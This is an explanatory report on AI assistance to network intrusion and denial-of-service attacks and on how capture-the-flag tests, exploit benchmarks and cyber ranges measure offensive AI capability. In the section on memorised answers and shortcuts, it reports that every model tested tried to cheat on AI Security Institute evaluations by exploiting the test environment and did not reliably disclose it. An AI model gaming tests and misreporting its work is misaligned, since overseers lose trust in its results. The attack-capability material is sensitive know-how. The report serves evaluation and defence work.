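# AI assistance to network intrusion and denial-of-service attacks: the evidence and how cyber ranges measure it

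## How the attacks work and where AI can help

Network intrusion means gaining, and then extending, unauthorised access to a computer network. An intruder usually wants something inside the network, such as files to steal or machines to lock until the owner pays. Denial of service means making a website, server or other online service unavailable to its users. An attacker can sometimes do this without breaking into anything.

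Both kinds of attack are much older than current AI. Attackers can now get help from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code and can also operate other software. Defenders can use them too, for instance to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It is hard to establish how much AI helps attackers, because criminals do not publish how long their work took or how often it failed, and researchers cannot attack randomly chosen companies to find out. Researchers instead rely on short security puzzles, simulated networks known as cyber ranges, experiments in which some people get AI and others do not, authorised tests on live systems, and reports from companies that have caught attackers. These measure different things, and it is easy to mistake one kind of result for another.

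### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion is a sequence of steps, and failure at any of them can end it. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, divides the sequence into fifteen "tactics", each of them something the attacker is trying to achieve. Five stages are enough to follow most of the evidence on AI:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target in order to plan the attack.
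2. Initial access: the attacker gets into the network, for example with a stolen password or through a flaw in a machine that faces the internet.
3. Gaining privileges: the attacker, who often starts with the limited rights of an ordinary user, obtains the rights of an administrator.
4. Moving between machines ("lateral movement"): the attacker uses the first machine to reach others on the same network.
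5. Reaching the goal: the attacker steals the data, or alters, interrupts or destroys the systems.

Attackers don't follow the listed order strictly. They need to do a little more reconnaissance for each new machine, and they use some of MITRE's other tactics, such as hiding and keeping a foothold, throughout the attack.

Several of these stages may depend on a vulnerability, a weakness in software or its setup. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For many vulnerabilities the software's maker has already issued a fix, and attackers look for owners who have not installed it. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the maker when someone finds or uses it, so no fix exists and even careful owners are exposed. An attacker can start from a public description of a known flaw, but finding a zero-day is original research that can take an expert months.

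AI can be of some use at every stage. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorted the activity of malicious accounts it had banned into the ATT&CK categories and found AI use from reconnaissance through to the final damage. But using AI at a stage does not mean it mattered there. A better guide is whether the stage is a bottleneck, meaning one that takes the most time, money or skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) made bottlenecks the centre of Google DeepMind's approach to testing. Suppose an intrusion takes ten hours, two of them spent on reconnaissance. A tool that does the reconnaissance ten times faster brings the total down to 8.2 hours, so the attack is only about 1.2 times as fast. If the attacker lacks the skill to gain privileges, faster reconnaissance only makes the attack fail sooner.

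The bottleneck also depends on who is attacking. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2024, assessed each level of attacker separately. For novices, the analysts expected AI to help most with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving something away, and not to help with moving between machines. For the most capable states, they saw a realistic possibility of help with malware and exploits. These judgements covered the following two years and concerned much weaker models, but estimates of how much AI helps still need to specify the stage of the attack and the type of attacker.

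### Three ways to make a service fail

A denial-of-service attack can come from one machine or from many. An attack from many machines is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, and the machines often form a botnet, a large set of compromised devices under one party's control. Sorting the attacks by what makes the service fail is more useful here than sorting them by the number of machines.

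In a flood, the attacker sends enough traffic to fill the target's connection or overload its equipment, so ordinary users cannot get through. The attacker needs the capacity to send that much traffic, which in practice means a botnet or something like one.

Exhausting an application takes less traffic. The attacker sends requests that look more or less ordinary but take a lot of work to answer, until the server has no processing power left for other users. The attacker needs some knowledge of how the application behaves.

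The remaining kind of denial-of-service attack crashes the service. Some programs have a flaw that makes them stop when they receive a particular input, so a single request can be enough and the volume of traffic hardly matters. The attacker needs to know of such a flaw, and finding one is much the same work as finding a vulnerability for an intrusion.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, classifies the attacks a little differently. Its *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), written with the FBI and a centre that supports state and local governments, sorts them into volume, protocol and application attacks. The application category includes both attacks that exhaust a target's resources and attacks that make it malfunction. Protocol attacks exploit weaknesses in the rules by which machines exchange data, and they can also either slow a target down or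 break it. CISA adds that attackers combine the techniques.

How much AI can help probably depends mainly on what each attack requires. A language model does not give an attacker more bandwidth, but it might help with the software that controls a botnet, or with assembling one, which means repeating an intrusion across thousands of devices. Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar point when they suggested that automation could lower the barriers to large DDoS attacks. Exhaustion and crash attacks are limited mainly by knowledge of the target's software, so a model that reads code well could help much more directly with those.

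### From answering questions to acting alone

People use AI to help with attacks in roughly three ways. In the simplest, a person asks a chatbot questions and carries out the attack themselves. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of security tests for Meta's Llama 3 models, included a test of this arrangement, called "copilot", to find out whether the chatbot could make novice or experienced attackers quicker and more skilled.

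At the next level of assistance, the model runs tools itself. It might scan a network or write and run a program, while a person sets the goals, checks the results and steps in when something goes wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the human usually supplies the strategy and breaks the operation into manageable pieces, and the model does the technical subtasks.

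At the far end, a person states a goal and the model chooses and carries out the steps on its own until it succeeds or uses up its allowance. An agent is an AI model that runs tools and acts over many steps instead of only answering questions, so the term covers both models that people direct and models that act alone. The boundary between the two is blurry. If a person restarts a frozen program but gives no other advice, most researchers would still say that the agent did the work.

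A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It also works under a token budget, a cap on how much text it may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, which are pieces of words. Rodriguez and colleagues tested one of Google's models on capture-the-flag tasks, self-contained security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string, the "flag". They allowed the model thirty interactions per challenge, each limited to a single command, and used two different scaffolds as a check on the results. A score on such tasks depends on the scaffold and the budget as well as the model, so the same model may do better with better tools or a larger budget.

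A model that answers security questions well may still be unable to carry out an attack, because the two draw on different abilities. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) gives a small example, in which the model improved on its predecessor in tests of security knowledge without a matching gain on capture-the-flag tasks. To carry out an attack, an agent has to keep track of what it has already done, choose the next step and notice when something has not worked. Bengio and colleagues report that the agents they surveyed typically failed by issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation and getting stuck on simple errors.

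Recovering from failed steps matters so much because small failure rates compound over a long attack. If an attack has twenty steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all twenty about 36% of the time (0.95^20). If it can notice each failure and retry that step once with the same odds, its chance of passing each step rises to 99.75%, and its chance of completing all twenty rises to about 95%. These figures don't estimate real success rates, because real steps are not independent and a failed step on a real network may set off an alarm. The ability to retry adds no knowledge, so it would hardly change the agent's score on a test made of questions.

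Poor results from people using a chatbot also don't show that an agent would fail, because the person has to know what to ask, carry out the advice correctly and not give up. RAND, a research organisation, has tested both arrangements on the same challenges. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which half the human participants had access to AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to agents. The agents ran on newer models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using agents from the effect of using better models.

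### Uplift, speed-up and cost per success

Uplift is the improvement in what a person achieves with AI over what the same kind of person achieves without it. For success rates the measure is a difference in percentage points:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

If 30 of 100 people complete a task with AI and 20 of 100 comparable people complete it without, the uplift is 10 percentage points. The uplift should be reported with the success rate without AI, because a rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 60% to 70% are both 10 points but mean very different things for security. The result also depends on what the group without AI can use. That group usually has ordinary internet access, so the experiment measures what AI adds beyond a search engine.

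*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Some researchers mean any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has on occasion used it to mean the gain from one version of a model to the next. Although the word suggests improvement, uplift as defined above can be zero or even negative, as when a chatbot wastes a beginner's afternoon with wrong advice.

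Speed-up is a ratio:

speed-up = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A speed-up of 2 means that people with AI finish in half the time. Researchers can compute it only from people who finish. If AI helps some weaker participants finish who would have failed without it, their slow times raise the AI group's average, and the speed-up looks smaller than it was for individual participants.

With agents, money becomes a natural measure as well:

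cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

An agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in four costs $20 per success, because the attacker also pays for the failed attempts. Researchers often count only the fees for using the model, as Sperisen and colleagues did, and leave out the time of the person supervising. A low success rate may not matter to an attacker who can try again, unless the failed attempts alert the people defending the network. Tests in which nobody monitors the network leave out that risk.

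These numbers don't show whether the human contributed anything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish separate scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI alone does as well as the pair, the user's skill no longer matters for that task.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse of a model, including refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans, and test results depend on whether they are on. A test with safeguards on gives an idea of what an ordinary customer could get from the product. The same test with them off shows what the model can do, which is closer to what someone who had bypassed the safeguards could get.

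### What "AI speeds up attacks" can mean

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the harm from a type of attack out of four quantities. In simplified form:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $50,000 of damage, the expected harm is $1 million a year. Doubling any of these four numbers doubles the expected harm. "AI speeds up attacks" could refer to any of them, and people use it to make at least four different claims.

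AI could increase the number of attackers by letting people without the skills do what previously took training. The relevant measure is uplift among novices. Aguirre and colleagues distinguish "onboarding" uplift, which gives a person the basic skills and motivation to start, from "execution" uplift, which improves performance across all the tasks. Onboarding uplift is the kind that would turn a bystander into an attacker. Even a large uplift in a laboratory does not show how many people want to attack anyone, which is the number in the formula.

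Another claim is that AI will make each attack faster. Speed matters most when attackers are in a race, as when a maker announces a flaw and its fix and attackers try to exploit the flaw before owners install the fix. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) reported that the time between disclosure and exploitation was already a matter of days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it. In an operation that lasts months, saving a few hours may change nothing.

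Running more attacks at once is different from running each one faster. Skilled people are scarce, and each can attend to only a few operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that agents will loosen this limit on expert labour. Agents can do this even if they are slower and less skilled than an expert, provided that an attacker can run a hundred copies with little supervision of each. The relevant measures are therefore cost per success and the human attention each attack takes, and a trial of people using chatbots provides little evidence on either.

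The last claim is that AI will produce attack methods that people have not used before. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from greater skill and greater scale, and connect it with autonomous systems. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected AI to work mainly by improving existing techniques up to 2027. It can be hard to tell whether a method is new. An agent that finds a zero-day has found an unknown vulnerability, but people have been finding zero-days for decades, and finding many of them with little effort would be evidence of greater scale. Evidence for a new method would have to be an attack that skilled humans could not have mounted, or at least had never thought of, which is much harder to demonstrate than a faster time or a higher score.

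## Short security tests and what they can measure

Many published scores for AI hacking ability come from short tests. An evaluator gives an agent one self-contained problem, usually a capture-the-flag task, and a program checks whether the agent found the flag. These tests are easy to repeat and mark, so evaluators can give the same problems to each new model and compare scores over the years. The best models now solve so many of the problems that some of these tests barely distinguish between them.

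### The UK AI Security Institute's tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023, keeps a private suite of 96 short tasks. They cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking web applications, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. The institute sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the levels for the 70 tasks that the institute uses when it compares new models with old ones:

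| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In these comparisons, each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The score for a level is the average success rate. The expert score is based on only eight tasks, so always solving one task that the previous model never solved raises it by 12.5 percentage points.

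Scores have risen quickly at every level. In late 2023 models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time, and by the end of 2025 the best ones succeeded about half the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert tasks for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had not been released to the public. By then AISI had raised the cap for practitioner and expert tasks to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times what it uses for long-run comparisons, so part of the 73% may come from the higher cap.

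### From success rates to a time horizon

Four levels are a coarse measure, because a model can improve a lot within one level. A time horizon puts the same results on a continuous scale by giving the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), the research non-profit that developed the method, observes that measuring models against people makes it easier to generalise to entirely new tasks.

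The calculation starts with how long each task takes a human expert. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the time for the rest. A model then attempts every task several times, which gives its success rate on each. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time, though there are many exceptions.

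The next step is to fit a curve through these points. AISI uses a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In its simplest form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(T / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, T is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. AISI's version also includes a penalty that discourages extreme fits, and it accounts for the token cap. For a hypothetical model with T = 2 hours and b = 0.7, a 30-minute task gives T / t = 4, so the right-hand side is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and p is about 80%. For an 8-hour task, the right-hand side is −1.4 and p is about 20%.

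A horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate. The same results give the invented model a horizon of two hours at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little without its success rate. AISI concentrates on the 80% horizon. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks are similar to those in the suite.

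To get a trend, AISI takes the horizon of the best model at each date and fits exponential growth to the series. In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows over a year by a factor of 2^(12/d):

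- With d = 8, the factor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8.
- With d = 4.7, the factor is 2^2.55, or about 5.9.

Starting from one hour, the slower rate leads to 8 hours after two years and the faster one to about 34, so the choice between these two estimates, made three months apart, matters a great deal for planning.

It isn't clear that progress itself sped up that much between the two estimates, since the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already called eight months an upper bound. Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but there are not many models in the series. METR's results for software engineering imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety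 researchers find* gives the firm's results as a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months (about 4.3-fold growth a year) since 2024.

The human times are a weak point in horizon estimates. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a public hacking competition and found that the horizon shifted with the share of the top human teams that counted as experts. Counting only the fastest people makes the tasks look shorter, which shortens the AI's horizon. The doubling time is less vulnerable, because if every human time is too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same.

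Tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security problems, sorts the tasks in one of its suites by predicted difficulty. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "easy" tasks, 15% of the "medium" ones and 17% of the "hard" ones. Newer models also do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

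### Running out of hard tasks

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't say how much better because its suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Within the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt, and it also solved the sixth every time when the evaluators removed the cap.

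The fitted curve is only well constrained if the model fails some tasks. If a model fails half the time on 10-hour tasks, the curve must pass close to that point, but if it almost never fails, a horizon of 20 hours fits the results about as well as one of 200. This is why AISI's error bars for the two models extend very far upwards. Without the token cap, the success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR says that many benchmarks based on human ability stop being useful once models get very good. Adding longer tasks would help for a while, but somebody has to build each one and find experts willing to spend a day or more on it. AISI already has few human timings for its six longest tasks.

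With a low token cap, models still fail some tasks, but the measured time horizon depends heavily on the cap. In July 2026 AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. If the longest task was still 12 hours, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. For models from the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If the doubling time at the low budget were 4.7 months, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling time of about 2.9 months.

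A cap distorts the trend partly because long tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's security tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. Token use varies considerably around this pattern, and Mythos Preview finished all of the longest tasks under the low cap. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low cap understates their ability more.

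AISI and Irregular had already measured the effect of larger token budgets on individual tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models would score considerably higher on cyber tests with more tokens than published evaluations typically allow, but that the gain would be much smaller on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. AISI's explanation is that tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit it has written.

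The higher budgets matter because attackers can afford them. At the 50-million-token cap, an average run cost the institute about $10, and every run cost less than $60. Evaluators have to pay for many tasks and many repeats, so they want to know where to stop. Irregular suggests plotting cost per success against the budget. At very low budgets the agent almost never succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The bottom of that curve is a reasonable place to set the cap, and roughly what a sensible attacker would spend.

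Scores also depend on the scaffold. After AISI spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A capped score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Turning known flaws into working exploits

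Capture-the-flag tasks mostly use small programs written for the purpose. As scores on these tasks approached the maximum, researchers responded partly by moving to flaws in real software, where the agent has to build a working exploit. These benchmarks vary a lot in what they count as success. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real flaws, the agent mainly has to make the flawed program crash. Models have become good at this. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports scores of 81.8%, 83.8% and 85.6% for three models from the first half of 2026. Crashing a program falls well short of taking control of it, which an attacker usually needs to do to steal data.

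*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path from crashing a program to controlling it into 16 steps that software can check. The agent has to reach the flawed code, make it misbehave, gain limited control over the program's memory, extend that control beyond a protective barrier, and run code of its own choosing. The test uses 41 flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome and Edge browsers that runs the code in web pages. The agent doesn't have to find the flaw, because it receives a description of it and the maker's fix. The test therefore resembles the race to exploit a flaw after its fix comes out.

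Each agent gets 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley chose a turn limit because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers. In May 2026 the eight publicly available models they tested routinely reached the flawed code and triggered crashes, but only GPT-5.5 managed to run its own code, on one flaw and only with OpenAI's scaffold. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws without a special scaffold.

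*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a broad set of 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of each flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default it doesn't see the fix. To succeed, it must retrieve a flag that only unauthorised code could read. With a two-hour limit, and with the models' safeguards and the targets' standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). No other model in the study solved more than 54. With the targets' defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

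By the study's estimates, GPT-5.5 cost about $34.55 per flaw, which comes to roughly $31,000 for all 898 flaws in the benchmark. It succeeded on 120 of them, so each working exploit cost about $260. The same calculation gives about $420 for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. An attacker could spend less per exploit by skipping the flaws that look hopeless.

These benchmarks did not stay hard for long. In September 2026, less than four months after the ExploitBench paper appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on it. OpenAI ran its tests without production safeguards:

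| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | 70% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 22.0% |
| OpenAI's own test on flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | – |

Reported ExploitGym scores are still well below 100%, but comparing them across sources is risky. OpenAI removed the time limit for its two models, while Wang and colleagues stopped every agent after two hours, so Astra's 42.4% and Mythos Preview's 17% are not directly comparable. The version of a model also matters. Neowin reports a June score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI built for security work and offered only to verified defenders. The later, general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored much lower, at 30.3%, although the conditions may have differed.

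### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A model with a perfect score on old flaws may have remembered the exploits rather than worked them out, a problem researchers call contamination. The oldest flaws in ExploitBench date from 2024, and Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw, so people have had good reason to write them. Once a fix is public, security researchers discuss it online and sometimes publish a finished exploit, and AI companies train their models on web text that may include both.

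OpenAI built a replacement test because models might recall published exploits. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), which also announced the company's first "Critical" cybersecurity rating for a model, the new test contains 20 severe V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. A model can't recall an exploit that was published after its training data ended. Newer models may be trained on text that includes these exploits, so evaluators have to keep collecting new flaws.

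Astra's score fell from 100% on the old flaws to 39.0% on the new ones. The 61-point drop may not all be due to memorisation, because the two sets differ in other ways. OpenAI notes that some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, in which case no one could score 100%. The 300-turn limit also held the models back, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5% instead of 5.5% when it hit fewer limits. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, and Astra's score was more than three times even Sol's higher figure. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have learned from a published exploit.

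Evaluators have other defences against memorised answers. AISI and Irregular keep their tasks private. Wang and colleagues had a second AI agent read the record of each successful attempt and reject it if the first agent had copied a public exploit or used an easier flaw than the intended one. But the judge is also a language model and can be wrong. Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges for that reason and relied on automatic checks with random values that change on every run. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) applies similar checks to five intermediate steps of attacks on the Linux and Windows kernels. These checks inspect the state of the kernel and ignore what the agent reports. Automatic checks are good at confirming that the agent got control but less good at detecting that it did so from memory, so they and AI judges complement each other.

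Shortcuts can inflate scores even on tasks that no model has seen before. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat, for instance by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. It also reported that the models did not reliably disclose this afterwards.

### What short tasks leave out

AISI points out that even the expert tasks test specific skills in isolation. The evaluator has already done part of the attacker's job by choosing the target, making sure it has a flaw and setting up a clean starting point. A mistake only uses up some of the agent's tokens.

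Short tasks also don't test whether a model can chain many steps together. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks but completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts. Irregular found a similar gap in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at Irregular's single-skill tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but its average success rate was 59% on CyScenarioBench, which consists of longer operations with several dependent stages. The longer operations also showed a larger improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 27% on them but had already scored 94% and 85% on the single-skill tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents these scenarios as a complement to skill tests, for measuring how a model behaves when each decision affects the next.

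Short tests also mostly leave out choosing what to attack. A capture-the-flag player has the large advantage of knowing that the puzzle has a solution, so giving up is always a mistake. An intruder has to decide which machine to work on and when to try another. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite removes part of the player's advantage by giving the agent an objective on real, current software or hardware with no planted flaw, although the evaluators still chose the targets. Astra solved 86 of its 226 tasks and Sol solved 34, and neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an extended scoring system that rates tasks on gathering intelligence, manipulating people, staying hidden and planning an operation, as well as on the technical skills that short tests usually cover.

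Stealth is probably the largest omission, because in most short tests nobody is watching for the failed attempts that could expose a real intruder. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons the institute moved beyond capture-the-flag tasks. Some short tests do cover evasion. In Irregular's, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, so the newer model made essentially no progress on evasion, while it reached 100% on the other single-skill tasks. There are only 22 single-skill tasks across all three areas, so the evasion scores come from few problems.

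## How a cyber range is built and scored

A cyber range is a simulated network of machines on which people can carry out attacks safely and measure the results. The machines usually exist only in software, so the operators can load a fresh copy if an attacker wrecks them. One large server can hold a small company's whole network, including its web servers, databases, staff computers and internal firewalls. A range can therefore test skills that short tests mostly leave out, such as choosing targets and chaining many steps.

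Armed forces and universities built cyber ranges to train people and test defences before AI agents existed. The US Department of Defense runs ranges that imitate military networks, from a handful of machines to thousands, for training, rehearsing missions and testing new systems. Virginia's state government set aside $4 million for a range to teach security to school and university students. Ranges have also hosted automated attackers. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs scanned machines, repaired flaws and competed with one another on an isolated network.

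Researchers who want to compare attackers need identical starting conditions for everyone and a full record of what each attacker did, so they can't help those who get stuck, as an instructor can when training a group.

### Skilled people on a simulated company network

The GAMBiT project used a range to study how people attack and whether defenders could exploit attackers' mental habits. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers. Every attacker spent two eight-hour days on a private copy of the same company network, which had about 40 virtual machines and simulated staff who browsed the web and sent email. The attackers all started from identical machines with the same tools, and their objectives changed every four hours.

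The researchers recorded keystrokes, network traffic and intrusion-detection alerts, and asked the attackers every hour what they were trying to do. In two of the experiments they also planted bait, such as a note pointing to passwords that offered quicker access at a higher risk of detection. The remaining experiment had no bait and served as the control.

Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, used a language model to sort the alerts from 33 of these attackers into ATT&CK categories. Reconnaissance made up 71% of the 1,964 recorded uses of a technique. Thirteen attackers left signs of moving between machines and only three left signs of taking data out, although stealing files was one of the aims. Attackers in the expert division did not use a significantly different mix of techniques from the others, but a modest difference could easily go undetected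 in a sample of 33.

The 71% figure probably overstates the share of the work that was reconnaissance, because scanning a network sets off many alerts, while a careful theft may set off none. Still, many skilled people had sixteen hours on a network designed to be attacked and left no sign of reaching the end, so an AI agent that doesn't finish a range is not necessarily worse than a professional. The GAMBiT experiments did not include AI agents, so they don't allow a direct comparison.

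### Where the attacker starts and what there is to find

A range's builders can start the attacker outside the network or inside it. Starting inside is called an assumed breach. Suppose an agent gets into a network 30% of the time and, once inside, takes it over half the time. It would score 50% on an assumed-breach test and 15% on a test of the same network from outside. The outside test is closer to a whole attack, but its score doesn't separately measure how good the agent is at the later stages.

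An attacker's score also depends on what it knows at the start. AgentCyberRange is a set of eight simulated company networks from Fudan University, and its agents start outside with only the addresses of the entry points. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with hints. GPT-5.5 compromised an average of 31.7% of the targets without hints. A map of the network made almost no difference (32.5%), but a map with details of the weaknesses raised the score to 46.3%. Finding the weak points was evidently a larger obstacle than finding the machines.

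All these research ranges have a planted path, a route to compromise that the builders put there. The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, follows one. A planted path guarantees that the range is solvable and gives evaluators something to count. It also makes the attacker's job easier, because a real company's network might have no usable route. Builders can offset some of this advantage with decoys. In AgentCyberRange, 113 of the 156 machines are not on the route, and agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness.

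An agent may find a route the builders didn't plan, and an automatic checker that only looks for the planned one will miss it. On a range without a planted path, any success would be stronger evidence of ability, but a failure would be hard to interpret because nobody would know whether there was a way in.

Building many networks also makes the results depend less on one builder's ideas. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, modeling some on real attacks such as the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other thirty by algorithm. The attack routes rely on known flaws and on mistakes such as passwords stored in readable files. A full solution takes between 5 and 104 tasks, depending on the network. Companies keep their network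 plans secret, so the team worked from public reports and earlier research.

The scaffold can matter more than any of these factors. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained something of value in 3 of the 40 MHBench networks with a general scaffold and an expert-written prompt, and in 37 with Incalmo, the team's own scaffold. With Incalmo, the model chooses broad tasks, such as infecting a particular machine, and specialised programs carry them out. Those programs use a library of known flaws and matching exploits, so the result of 37 depends partly on the library.

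### Defences and alarms

Some of the AgentCyberRange networks run antivirus software or restart their machines from time to time, so an agent has to keep a way back in. When the antivirus software deleted a program an agent had planted, the agent could often alter the program and quickly regain access. It is hard to tell how much the software lowered the scores, because the networks that run it also differ from the rest in other ways.

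An active defender is a person or system that watches the network and responds during the attack. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, measured the effect by running the same attacking agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, with and without AI defenders. Their smaller tests used two MHBench networks and gave the attacker an hour:

| Defence | Flags taken, 6 machines | Flags taken, 30 machines |
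|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A defender on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The zeros are less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders won by blocking connections so thoroughly that nobody could reach the servers. The researchers counted only flags, so the defenders were not penalised for this, but on a real network they would have taken their own company offline. A scoring rule can prevent this tactic. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a collection of security tests from the same company, includes attack-and-defence games that check every service each minute, award points for keeping it running and deduct points when it fails.

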